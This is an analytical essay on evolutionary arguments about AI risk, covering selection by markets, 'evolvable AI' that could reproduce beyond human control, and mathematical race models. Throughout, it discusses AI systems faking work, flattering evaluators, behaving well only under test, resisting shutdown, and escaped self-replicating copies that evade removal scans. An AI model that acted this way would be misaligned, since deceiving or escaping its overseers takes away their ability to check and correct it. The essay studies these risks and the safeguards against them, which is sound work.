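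Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He thinks people choosing between AI systems often have little real choice, because they have to keep up with their competitors. He sees no useful difference between natural selection and the decisions of a company that always picks the most competitive system, and he thinks almost the whole AI industry works this way.

Market competition does not necessarily select for selfish AI, because it can reward many different traits. A guide-dog school and a dogfighting ring both choose the dogs that best suit their purpose, but they end up with very different animals. Predicting how competition will shape AI requires knowing what customers, courts and governments reward and punish.

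### What competition did to aircraft and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich point to two dangerous technologies that became safer while companies and countries competed over them. One is commercial aviation, where airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records because they want passengers to trust them. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Hendrycks himself reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% over 20 years.

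Nuclear power is one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, even counting its accidents, although early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Some analysts now think its safety rules are excessive and have held back a technology that could have reduced air pollution and climate change.

These examples show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. But Boudry and Friederich say the outcome depends on consumers who care about safety, strict regulation and liability laws. Airline customers can die in a crash, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. A nuclear plant's customers may live hundreds of miles away, so they have less reason to pay for its safety, and regulators matter more. AI could likewise harm many people who aren't its customers. The history of these industries therefore supports regulating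 AI more than leaving it to the market.

AI is also harder to regulate. Inspectors of a nuclear reactor can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general AI could cause harm in ways nobody has listed. Boudry and Friederich accept this but see no reason why the difficulty would favour selfish systems, since AI with many uses would face many kinds of test.

They also admit that engineers understand aircraft much better than they understand AI models, but answer that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. The farmers' ignorance caused accidents, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous, but it did not turn breeding into blind selection. However, an AI, unlike a potato, may be able to tell when somebody is testing it, which makes ignorance of its inner workings more dangerous.

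Regulators also learned from accidents. Hendrycks cites the saying that aviation rules "are written in blood", and he wants AI rules to come before disasters. Investigators can look for the cause of a crash that kills 200 people, but nobody would be left to investigate human extinction.

### If people stop controlling which systems reproduce

Boudry and Friederich accept part of Hendrycks's conclusion. They would expect AI systems to develop a drive for self-preservation and resist being switched off if the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They call this "going feral", by analogy with farm animals that escape and choose their own mates, and think it could gravely endanger human societies. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), a response to a newer paper on evolvable AI, Boudry repeats that everything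 depends on the selection pressures and "who controls reproduction".

Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution, so even escaped systems might not undergo blind selection. This would not make people much safer, because the AI systems would have taken over the role of breeder and could choose which traits to select for.

### Traits that buyers cannot see

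Breeding has another weakness, which Boudry and Friederich mention only in a quotation from Darwin: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." A breeder can see whether a dog bites, but a company that buys an AI agent may see only its results. Hendrycks's textbook chapter *Evolutionary Pressures* says that people will copy the "more useful-seeming" models. If AIs can seem more useful than they are, competition may also favour those that do.

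When the US government tested cars' emissions to encourage cleaner engines, Volkswagen installed software that reduced emissions during the test and let them rise on the road. Hendrycks uses the case to argue that a test rewards whatever passes it, even if that isn't what its designers wanted. An AI that recognised a safety test could similarly behave well until the test ended.

Boudry and Friederich think this objection is close to circular. An AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the motives came from. For natural selection to be the cause, AI systems would also have to become slightly more selfish in each generation without their designers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich see no good reason to expect this.

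Their answer works well against the idea that market competition would slowly breed a secret plan to take over the world, but less well against simpler kinds of deception. Volkswagen's cars had no motives, yet they sold better than they would have if buyers and regulators had known the truth about their emissions. Similarly, an AI agent might fake its results because training rewarded answers that looked right.

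Suppose two coding agents can each complete 80 tasks out of 100. The first admits that it failed the other 20, and the second fakes them. Buyers who detect one fake in ten will catch two of the 20 and count the other 18 as successes, so the dishonest agent appears to have completed 98 tasks. If buyers subtract four successes for each fake they detect, its score is 98 − 8, or 90, which beats the honest agent's 80. If they detect one fake in four, they see 95 apparent successes and five fakes, so the dishonest agent scores 95 − 20, or 75, and loses to the honest one.

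Buyers can therefore select for honesty without catching every lie, as long as they check often enough and punish what they find. In this example, the two agents tie when buyers detect one fake in five. But the calculation assumes that the agent cannot tell which tasks buyers will check. If it can, it will fake only the others, and more checks of the same kind will not help. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, and AI buyers likewise need checks that look like ordinary use.

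Harris (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. If deceiving human evaluators helps AI systems to reproduce, selection will favour deception along with ability, though selecting on objective criteria could reduce the problem. Success is harder to fake when a program has to run than when a report has to persuade, but many things people want from AI, such as good advice, have no such simple test.

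### What is left of the argument

Market competition favours profitable traits, and selfishness is not always one of them. Whether a harmful trait is profitable depends on who notices it and who suffers from it.

| Trait | Who can notice it | Who suffers | Likely effect of competition without rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | The buyer, immediately | The buyer | Removes it |
| Flattery | The buyer, who may enjoy it | The buyer, later on | Spreads it |
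| Faked work | The buyer, after a good check | The buyer | Spreads it where checks are rare |
| Breaking the law for profit | The owner, who may not object | Other people | Spreads it |
| Being hard to replace | The buyer, when trying to leave | The buyer | Spreads it, because the developer profits |

By selecting for these traits, competition could weaken the constraints people rely on, even if it never produced the power-hungry machines that Zador and LeCun considered unlikely. Faked work makes oversight less reliable, and a system that is hard to replace is also hard to switch off. None of these traits is a drive to dominate or would end humanity by itself.

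This part of Hendrycks's argument holds despite the criticism. It does not depend on his special sense of "selfish", because an obedient AI weapon can kill as many people as a selfish one. Ramsey and Tao also reject selfishness as the source of the danger, as they state in the title of their 2026 article in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*.

People can foresee a danger and still have a reason to accept it. Hendrycks imagines a war in which a government expects a 10% chance of losing control if it gives its AI weapons more autonomy, and certain defeat if it refuses while the enemy goes ahead. The government may well accept that risk, and such risks add up if governments keep taking them. An agreement that both sides could verify would give them a reason to refuse, and Hendrycks's call for cooperation assumes such agreements are possible.

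## What would change if AI systems reproduced without human control

As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they can stop copying one that behaves badly. *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), examines what could happen if people lost that power. Viktor Müller, who studies how viruses evolve, wrote the paper with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and Eörs Szathmáry, a theoretical biologist who helped develop the idea of major transitions in evolution.

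Müller and colleagues use the term "evolvable AI" for AI systems whose components, learning rules or conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. A component could be the written instructions an agent starts with, and the conditions of use include which computers it can run on. They think current research may soon produce such systems. They suggest that the ability to evolve could be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence, because a system that could evolve might keep becoming more complex without human help.

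### Breeders and ecosystems

In the breeder scenario, which Boudry and Friederich call domestication, people decide which systems reproduce. Programmers have worked this way since the 1960s with genetic algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions to a problem, keep the best ones and vary them again. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes a newer case from the paper, AutoML-Zero, which rediscovered some core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations.

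In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce without human control, and those that copy themselves most successfully become the most common. Tom Ray built a small version of this, called Tierra, more than 30 years ago. Programs a few dozen instructions long copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. They evolved several strategies that Ray had not programmed. Parasites left out the lengthy copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. The hosts evolved resistance, and then hyperparasites appeared, which exploited the parasites. Some programs cooperated, until cheats invaded their groups.

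Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication in an ecosystem "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". Tierra is good evidence for this because its programs could not think or plan. It is weaker evidence about how fast modern AI would evolve. A Tierra program could copy itself almost instantly, but a leading language model runs only on expensive chips, so each new copy would be much harder to make.

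Some current research has features of both scenarios. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, and the more successful versions produce others. Müller and colleagues think methods like this are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, because an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores in two sets of programming tests that people chose. He is right that people still control the selection, but the agents now produce the variation that human engineers used to produce, so people control less of the process than before.

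### How imperfect control selects for escape

An antibiotic kills the vulnerable bacteria and leaves any resistant ones to multiply with less competition. Müller and colleagues expect something similar if people try to remove AI systems that copy themselves. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they warn that control "(unless 100% efficient) will select for the capability to circumvent the control".

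Suppose a million copies of a program are loose on the internet, and 100 of them happen to be good at hiding. A weekly scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the hidden ones, and every copy that survives makes one more before the next scan. After three weeks fewer than 600 copies remain, but nearly all of them are good at hiding. Their number grows by 80% a week, so thirteen weeks later there are more than a million copies again.

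Imperfect control can still work. If the scan deleted 60% of the hidden copies, their number would fall by 20% a week. They would die out, even though they survived better than the ordinary copies. The population can recover only if some variant makes copies faster than people delete them. People eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, but Boudry notes that it is the only infectious human disease they have eradicated. A program that kept changing might also end up in a better hiding place before the last copies disappeared.

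### Why breeding for intelligence differs from breeding cattle

Müller and colleagues also doubt that people would stay in control as breeders. Farmers bred cattle for milk and meat, which didn't make the animals better at escaping. Thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. AI developers, however, select for intelligence, which could make their systems better at deceiving people and escaping. Steven Novella points out in *Evolving AI* (2026) that nobody has ever bred an animal more intelligent than humans.

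Boudry answers that programmers have been making chess programs stronger for decades, yet the programs are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster. He thinks a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example shows that ability does not by itself create a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it could not escape anyway. An agent that manages servers needs many of the same skills it would use to copy itself to another server. Breeding for intelligence could therefore make escape easier without making AI more likely to attempt it. An attempt would need another cause, such as a criminal's instructions or the instrumental goals that Omohundro and Bostrom described. Boudry calls the argument from instrumental goals "weak and speculative", which explains much of his confidence in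 breeding.

### Why harm does not require superior intelligence

Müller and colleagues argue that evolving AI could manipulate people long before it surpassed them in intelligence. They point to the rabies virus, which has no brain but changes the behaviour of infected mammals in ways that help it spread. The Brighter Side of News reports that language models can already exploit people's desire for affection and attention. An earlier paper, *Robot Evolution*, similarly argued that evolving robots with only the intelligence of animals could do serious harm, especially if they cooperated like ants or wasps.

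Cyanobacteria and the plants that changed the atmosphere in the Late Devonian both did great damage without manipulating anybody. The oxygen that cyanobacteria released made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. People and AI systems both need resources such as electricity, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that an efficient self-replicating system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

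Rabies still kills many people but has never come close to ending humanity, so it is evidence that simple replicators can do harm, not that they can cause extinction. Cyanobacteria changed the whole planet, but they took many millions of years and nobody was trying to stop them. To have a similar effect on people, AI would have to spread faster than they could respond.

### How AI could inherit what it learns

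AI systems could evolve by passing on traits they acquire, as the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck thought living things did. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he gained at work, but an AI agent could record how it solved a problem, and every later copy would start with the solution. Developers can also store what a model has learned in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, or merge the parameters of several models. An AI system might even work out which ability would help it to spread and look for suitable code online. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), compares this to bacteria that pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from other lineages instead of acquiring resistance through mutation.

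Programs that pass on what they learn could adapt much faster than by natural selection alone. If one program in a million has a useful trait and its share of the population doubles every generation, the trait takes about 20 generations to become universal. A program that learned the trait could give it to all its descendants at once. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of a population whose environment has changed. Natural selection can take arbitrarily long if the best-adapted individuals are rare at first, but inherited learning removes this delay if the learning works well enough. The population adapts even faster if each individual also generates several variants of itself and keeps the best.

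Extra search has diminishing returns in the model. Even on the easiest problems, going from 100 variants to 1,000 adds only about as much speed as going from 10 to 100, and on harder problems the gain approaches a ceiling. Lo and Zhao also show that if the test guiding the search rewards the wrong behaviour, more variants bring the population to that behaviour sooner, while its scores keep rising. This is a danger in the breeder scenario too, since breeders can choose a bad test.

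### The safeguards that Müller and colleagues propose

Müller and colleagues want rules that act on each of the conditions for evolution:

- Replication: an AI system would need a person's approval before it deployed itself or moved to another machine.
- Heredity: developers would treat adapters, modified models and merged models as genetic material, record where they came from and have them reviewed.
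- Selection: routine tests would make deception costly, so that deceptive systems were less likely to spread.

They also recommend licences, audits and staged releases. Above all, they want central human control over AI reproduction, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete".

No government today can control all copying of AI systems. Anyone can download an openly released model and copy it, and a worldwide rule would have to work even on people who ignore the law. Control would be easier to keep than to regain, because every failed attempt to remove a population of escaped systems would favour those hardest to remove.

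Müller and colleagues would let AI evolve only in a sandbox, a computing environment with no connection to the outside world. Novella doubts this is enough, because a deceptive system might persuade its developers that it was safe, and they would then release it.

### Whether breeding AI is safe

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded the same month in *Reply to Boudry*. Boudry then continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?* on his website. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree about how near the danger is and whether AI is safe while people still control its reproduction.

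One dispute is about who counts as a breeder of AI. Companies select for helpfulness, but users can modify open models for other purposes, and online platforms may favour AI that keeps people's attention or gets past filters. Müller and colleagues think this selection resembles ecology more than farming. Boudry compares it to medieval plant and dog breeding, which thousands of people did without a central plan. Those breeders wanted different things, so their dogs evolved in many directions, and he expects the same of AI. If somebody breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's intentions, as it does when a tobacco company designs a cigarette.

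Boudry is right that breeding by humans is not blind selection, but it still matters for safety. An AI that a criminal has bred to get past filters would also be harder to find if it escaped, so human breeders could give AI systems the traits that would later help them survive and reproduce without human control.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deceptive AI could gain influence over people and use it to acquire more abilities, including reproduction. Boudry replies that a language model only appears to deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't understand the trick, but its genes spread when the trick works, whereas a model gains nothing from fooling a user. He adds that companies retrain models that lie, so deception makes a model less likely to survive.

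His distinction helps explain where deception comes from, but imitated deception can do as much harm as real deception, just as imitated resistance to being switched off can do as much harm as real resistance. Retraining also removes only the lies that somebody notices.

The remaining dispute about the breeding analogy is whether testing an AI's behaviour is enough. As AI becomes more complex, people will have to judge it by its behaviour alone, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a model does something catastrophic once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A billion tasks in real use would then produce about a thousand catastrophes. Boudry accepts that relying on behaviour is "not without risk" and repeats that breeders managed without knowing any genetics. But every copy of a model can have the same flaw, whereas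 a vicious dog can bite only the people near it.

### How near the danger is

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) reviewed the debate in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* and found it largely abstract, which left open how serious or near the threat was. In April, Müller and colleagues wrote that known agents could not fully replicate themselves. In their July reply, they cited tests in which AI systems had copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They acknowledged that this was not yet evolution, but said it made a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

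In their original paper, Müller and colleagues also asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have always controlled the evolution of AI. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread their point, which was that people knew before the pandemic how new diseases could reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts this, because many epidemiologists had expected the next pandemic to be influenza.

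His objection about the virus is the more useful one because it concerns how much evolution a dangerous replicator needs. A virus had to evolve all its abilities, but an escaped AI would start with whatever skills its developers had given it, possibly including programming and persuasion, so it might need far fewer generations to become dangerous. It would also start with its training in obedience. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Nobody knows how many generations of uncontrolled copying would wear away an AI's obedience training.

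### How bad an escape would be

Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually escape, by accident or because somebody releases them, and that removing them all would then be very hard. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has continued for decades without a catastrophe. Obedient AI systems would help to hunt down the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey.

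A parasite that kills its last host dies too, and AI that reproduced without human control would be in a similar position for as long as it depended on human labour. But a parasite with several host species can survive the loss of one. A fungus that infects hundreds of amphibian species, for example, has probably driven dozens of them to extinction, while it survives in others that tolerate it. AI could likewise survive human extinction if robots could do the work it needed from people.

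Boudry notes another exception, in which humans drove several species of large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, but he stresses that those animals had no intelligent allies. His forecast therefore depends on domesticated AI being at least as powerful as feral AI and staying domesticated while fighting it.

### The appeal to precaution

Müller and colleagues argue in their reply that governments should act before they know how near the danger is. They cite the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. They go further than the declaration, arguing that because society could collapse, people must prepare for the worst outcome experts consider possible.

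Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. His examples again include nuclear power, along with the AstraZeneca vaccine, which several countries suspended during the pandemic over a risk of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine. He is more sympathetic to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's narrower principle, which applies only to dangers that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

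How much this disagreement matters depends on the policy. A ban on releasing agents that copy themselves would have few drawbacks, since most useful products can work without that ability, and Boudry supports it without relying on the precautionary principle. Strict licensing of open models would have greater drawbacks, because researchers and small companies use them for harmless work. The Rio Declaration's own wording about cost-effective measures would provide a way to weigh those drawbacks, but preparing only for the worst outcome would not.

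### Turning the warning into thresholds

A regulator would also need to know when a particular system had become evolvable. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five properties. An agent that runs an online shop could have all of them:

| Property | What it might look like in the shop's agent |
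|---|---|
| Replication | It starts new copies of itself when orders increase |
| Heredity | Each copy receives the instructions and memories of an earlier one |
| Variation | The copies rewrite their own instructions |
| Selection | The owner keeps the copies that sell the most |
| Access to the outside world | The copies can rent servers |

None of these features would alarm the shop's owner, yet together they could let the agent evolve. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records, much as a dog breeder keeps pedigrees, and to be able to revoke each variant. They would also bar agents from renting computing power or deploying themselves without supervision. Tests agreed in advance would check that an agent still accepted shutdown in unfamiliar conditions. Regulators would ask "Can this system become a lineage?" instead of how capable a model is.

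These proposals are easier to enforce than a general demand for human control, but most of them are prohibitions rather than measurements. A regulator could add a measure like those epidemiologists use for diseases, such as the average number of new copies each copy makes without a person's approval. If that number were below one, an escaped population would shrink. But somebody would have to measure it safely, before any escape, in conditions close enough to the real internet to be informative.

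### What a major evolutionary transition is

*Evolvable AI* warns in its subtitle of "a new major transition in evolution". Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the idea of major transitions in 1995 to describe changes in how living things store and pass on information. In many of these transitions, things that had reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Genes joined into chromosomes, for example, and single cells into bodies. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* reports that critics thought the original list of eight transitions lacked unity. The list included human language, although speakers have not merged into a larger organism.

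Müller and colleagues see some of the same signs in AI. It is becoming more complex, developers have new ways of passing on changes between models, and agents increasingly work in teams. But according to The Brighter Side of News, the paper says AI has not crossed two thresholds, because it still depends on people to maintain it and developers still limit its open-ended evolution. Brooks adds that similar trends occur on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition.

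Szathmáry fears that AI will "replace or at least dominate humans" in such a transition. Earlier transitions generally did not replace the older forms of life. Bacteria still live almost everywhere on Earth, long after some of their relatives became parts of more complex cells. Even if AI did begin a new major transition, humans would not necessarily disappear.

### Humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

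The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could instead merge into a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes once did when they formed the first complex cell (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). People might provide reproduction and energy, while AI would manage information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on careers and choice of partners.

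Natural selection could act on a human-AI pair only if the pair had offspring that resembled it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests this could happen if everyone carried an AI device and each child received one with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. People and devices that worked well together would leave more descendants, and over time each would come to depend on the other.

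A society could impose this arrangement at first, and Rainey describes a similar experiment with bacteria. His colleagues mixed red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded the half of the mixtures furthest from an equal balance and used the rest to start new ones. After 35 rounds the balanced mixtures had survived. When the researchers discarded wells at random, the green bacteria took over because they grew faster.

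The experiment shows that outside selection can hold two partners together, but people reproduce much more slowly than bacteria. At 25 years per generation, 35 rounds would take 875 years. Rainey thinks such a transition could begin very soon, but developers would replace the AI many times before natural selection had much effect on the humans.

A merger is only one of several possibilities. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, considers AI that never reproduces but changes the conditions in which people evolve. He also describes what happens when part of an organism begins to evolve separately. The facial cancer of Tasmanian devils began in one animal's cells and now spreads from devil to devil as a separate lineage. Something that starts as part of its maker can become a partner or a parasite, and Rainey writes that the course of evolution is "not predetermined".

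Hochberg calls a merger "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because participants in many past transitions lost some autonomy but formed more complex and stable life. That may be little comfort to the participants, since a skin cell, for example, lives and dies as the body requires. A merger that people could never reverse might be another form of gradual disempowerment. Rainey himself worries that somebody could set up the arrangement for malevolent purposes.

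Calling something a major transition does not show that it will happen. According to *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Maynard Smith and Szathmáry believed that the past transitions could easily have failed to occur and that there may never be another. Another view is that evolution will always produce some major transitions if it can continue without limit. That view would apply to AI only if people allowed AI to evolve without limit. Steels calls it "inevitable" that developers will use the power of evolution, but they can do that as breeders. Szathmáry warns that AI may replace or dominate humans "if we fail to act".

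## Mathematical models of selection and of racing between developers

Some writers argue that competition alone makes catastrophe inevitable, because companies and countries that take precautions fall behind those that do not. Researchers have tested this reasoning with two kinds of mathematical model. Selection models describe which AI systems become common, and race models describe how much risk developers choose to take.

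### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price found an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In the form that Harris uses, it is:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + E(z′ − z)

Here z is the amount of the trait, f is fitness, a bar means the population average, and z′ is the average amount of the trait among a parent's copies. The covariance is the selection term, which is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. The rest is the mutation term. It is the average difference in the trait between copies and their parents, with each parent weighted by the number of copies it leaves.

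Suppose a company runs two variants of an AI assistant in equal numbers, and one of them flatters its evaluators. The evaluators like this, so the flatterer gets 1.2 copies for each copy of the other. With z set to 1 for the flatterer and 0 for the other variant, the average z is the flatterer's share. If copying is exact, the mutation term is zero and the selection term raises that share from 50% to about 54.5% in one round. After ten rounds it is about 86%. If the evaluators penalise flattery instead, and the flatterer gets only 0.8 copies for each copy of the other, its share falls to about 10% after ten rounds. The two cases differ only in the rule for allocating copies.

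People can also change the mutation term. Suppose evaluators keep rewarding flattery, but each round developers retrain a tenth of the flatterer's copies to stop flattering. The flatterer's share then falls slowly from 50% towards 40%. If developers retrained more than a sixth of the copies each round, the flatterer would eventually disappear.

Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930, is the special case in which the trait is fitness itself and there is no mutation:

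Δf̄ = Var(f)/f̄

A variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. In the example, it rises from 1.1 to about 1.109 in the first round if evaluators reward flattery, and from 0.9 to about 0.911 if they penalise it. Average fitness therefore rises whether the assistants become more or less honest. In these terms, Hendrycks argues that selfishness and fitness have a positive covariance. The equation alone cannot establish whether he is right, so testing the claim requires evidence, such as the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built.

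### AI systems that design their successors

Fisher's theorem fails when copies differ a lot from their parents, as they might if AI systems designed their own successors. Harris's model from April 2026 therefore replaces small mutations with a branching tree of possible programs. Each program has fixed probabilities of designing various successors, and no line of descent returns to an earlier program. People cannot choose what a program designs, but they set its fitness by deciding how much computing power its successors get, so the model describes the breeder scenario.

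Fitness does not have to rise in this model. Each program might design a slightly worse one, leaving people nothing better to choose. A program's immediate fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have 1.5. A's line is three times as large after one generation, but B's is larger by the fourth. Harris measures long-run success with a "lineage exponent", the long-run average growth of a program's descendants per generation. It is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

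Harris proves that fitness approaches its highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which produces only further copies of itself. Locked copies keep an earlier design available if its successors turn out badly. Without the upper limit, programs with very low fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers.

If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, the danger could remain even when almost every program was close to maximum fitness. Harris finds that selection can favour deception along with ability, assuming that fitness is the sum of a reward for each and that the two traits evolve independently. Under the locking conditions, both traits rise to their maximum. If ability can add at most 10 points and deception at most 4, the population's fitness approaches 14 rather than the 10 possible through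 ability alone.

The same proof would imply that selection favours honesty if programs lost points for deception, but evaluators can only deduct points for deception they notice. Harris advises using objective criteria, which avoids this problem because programs would gain nothing by fooling people, though they might still exploit flaws in the test. He also recommends limiting fitness.

Lo and Zhao's model can be used to calculate how much a flawed criterion slows a lineage's growth. Individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. If the first succeeds in 70% of generations, a lineage grows fastest when 70% of its members choose it, because a lineage that always makes the same choice dies out the first time that choice fails. An evaluator that rewarded an even split would reduce the lineage's growth by about 8% per generation. Selection by real results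 can eventually correct such an error, but perhaps slowly.

The programs in Harris's model cannot communicate, form alliances, merge their code or respond to what people do, although developers already merge models and run agents in teams. His convergence results describe the distant future and do not give the number of generations convergence would take. People control the computing power throughout the model, so it cannot show whether they would lose that control.

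### Trading safety for speed

Race models help explain why developers might accept a dangerous rule. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report that became a journal article in 2016, presents the best-known one. In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

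A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team wins one time in n, and its AI is then more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more.

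The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Only their own | 56% | 67% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

More enmity (e) always raises the danger, and more teams usually do. Knowledge raises it too, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. A higher μ lowers the danger because skipping precautions then gains a team less. Adding teams can sometimes lower it as well. If μ is 10, e is 1 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

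People can change several of these quantities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust and sharing discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise to share exceptional profits, so losing the race would hurt a company less.

### Races with more than one round

In the original model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) use a game in which developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Unsafe work is faster, and developers share each round's income in proportion to their speed. The 2019 version adds a chance that others find out about unsafe work, in which case the developer earns nothing that round. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, a developer who uses it against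 one safe rival earns 60% of the income instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of safety work and the prize for finishing first, a chance of discovery above one in six would remove this advantage.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar game in pairs. Unsafe choices paid more and moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The 90% group did not choose unsafe work significantly less often than the 60% group, and players' general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. Players were more likely to choose unsafe work after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when behind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language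 models followed more extreme policies than people in this game.

The results suggest that warnings about danger may reduce risk-taking less than easing the fear of falling behind. But the researchers found the effects of opponents and race position in exploratory analyses, after the data did not support their original hypotheses. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the players did not face a shared catastrophe.

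### When firms slow down for their own profit

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that share the danger and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured against a top development speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

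| Effective hazard | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing |

Pacing here means that the firms advance no faster than safety research does. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so firms facing a hazard of 0.9 might either race or pace. If safety research sped up, raising g to 0.75, and the hazard stayed at 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and permanent racing would no longer be stable.

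Low risk therefore offers no protection, because it makes firms race. If the hazard is positive but stays below the lower limit, and nobody changes the incentives, the risk accumulates until disaster is certain in this model. Of all the results from these models, this one comes closest to supporting the claim of inevitability.

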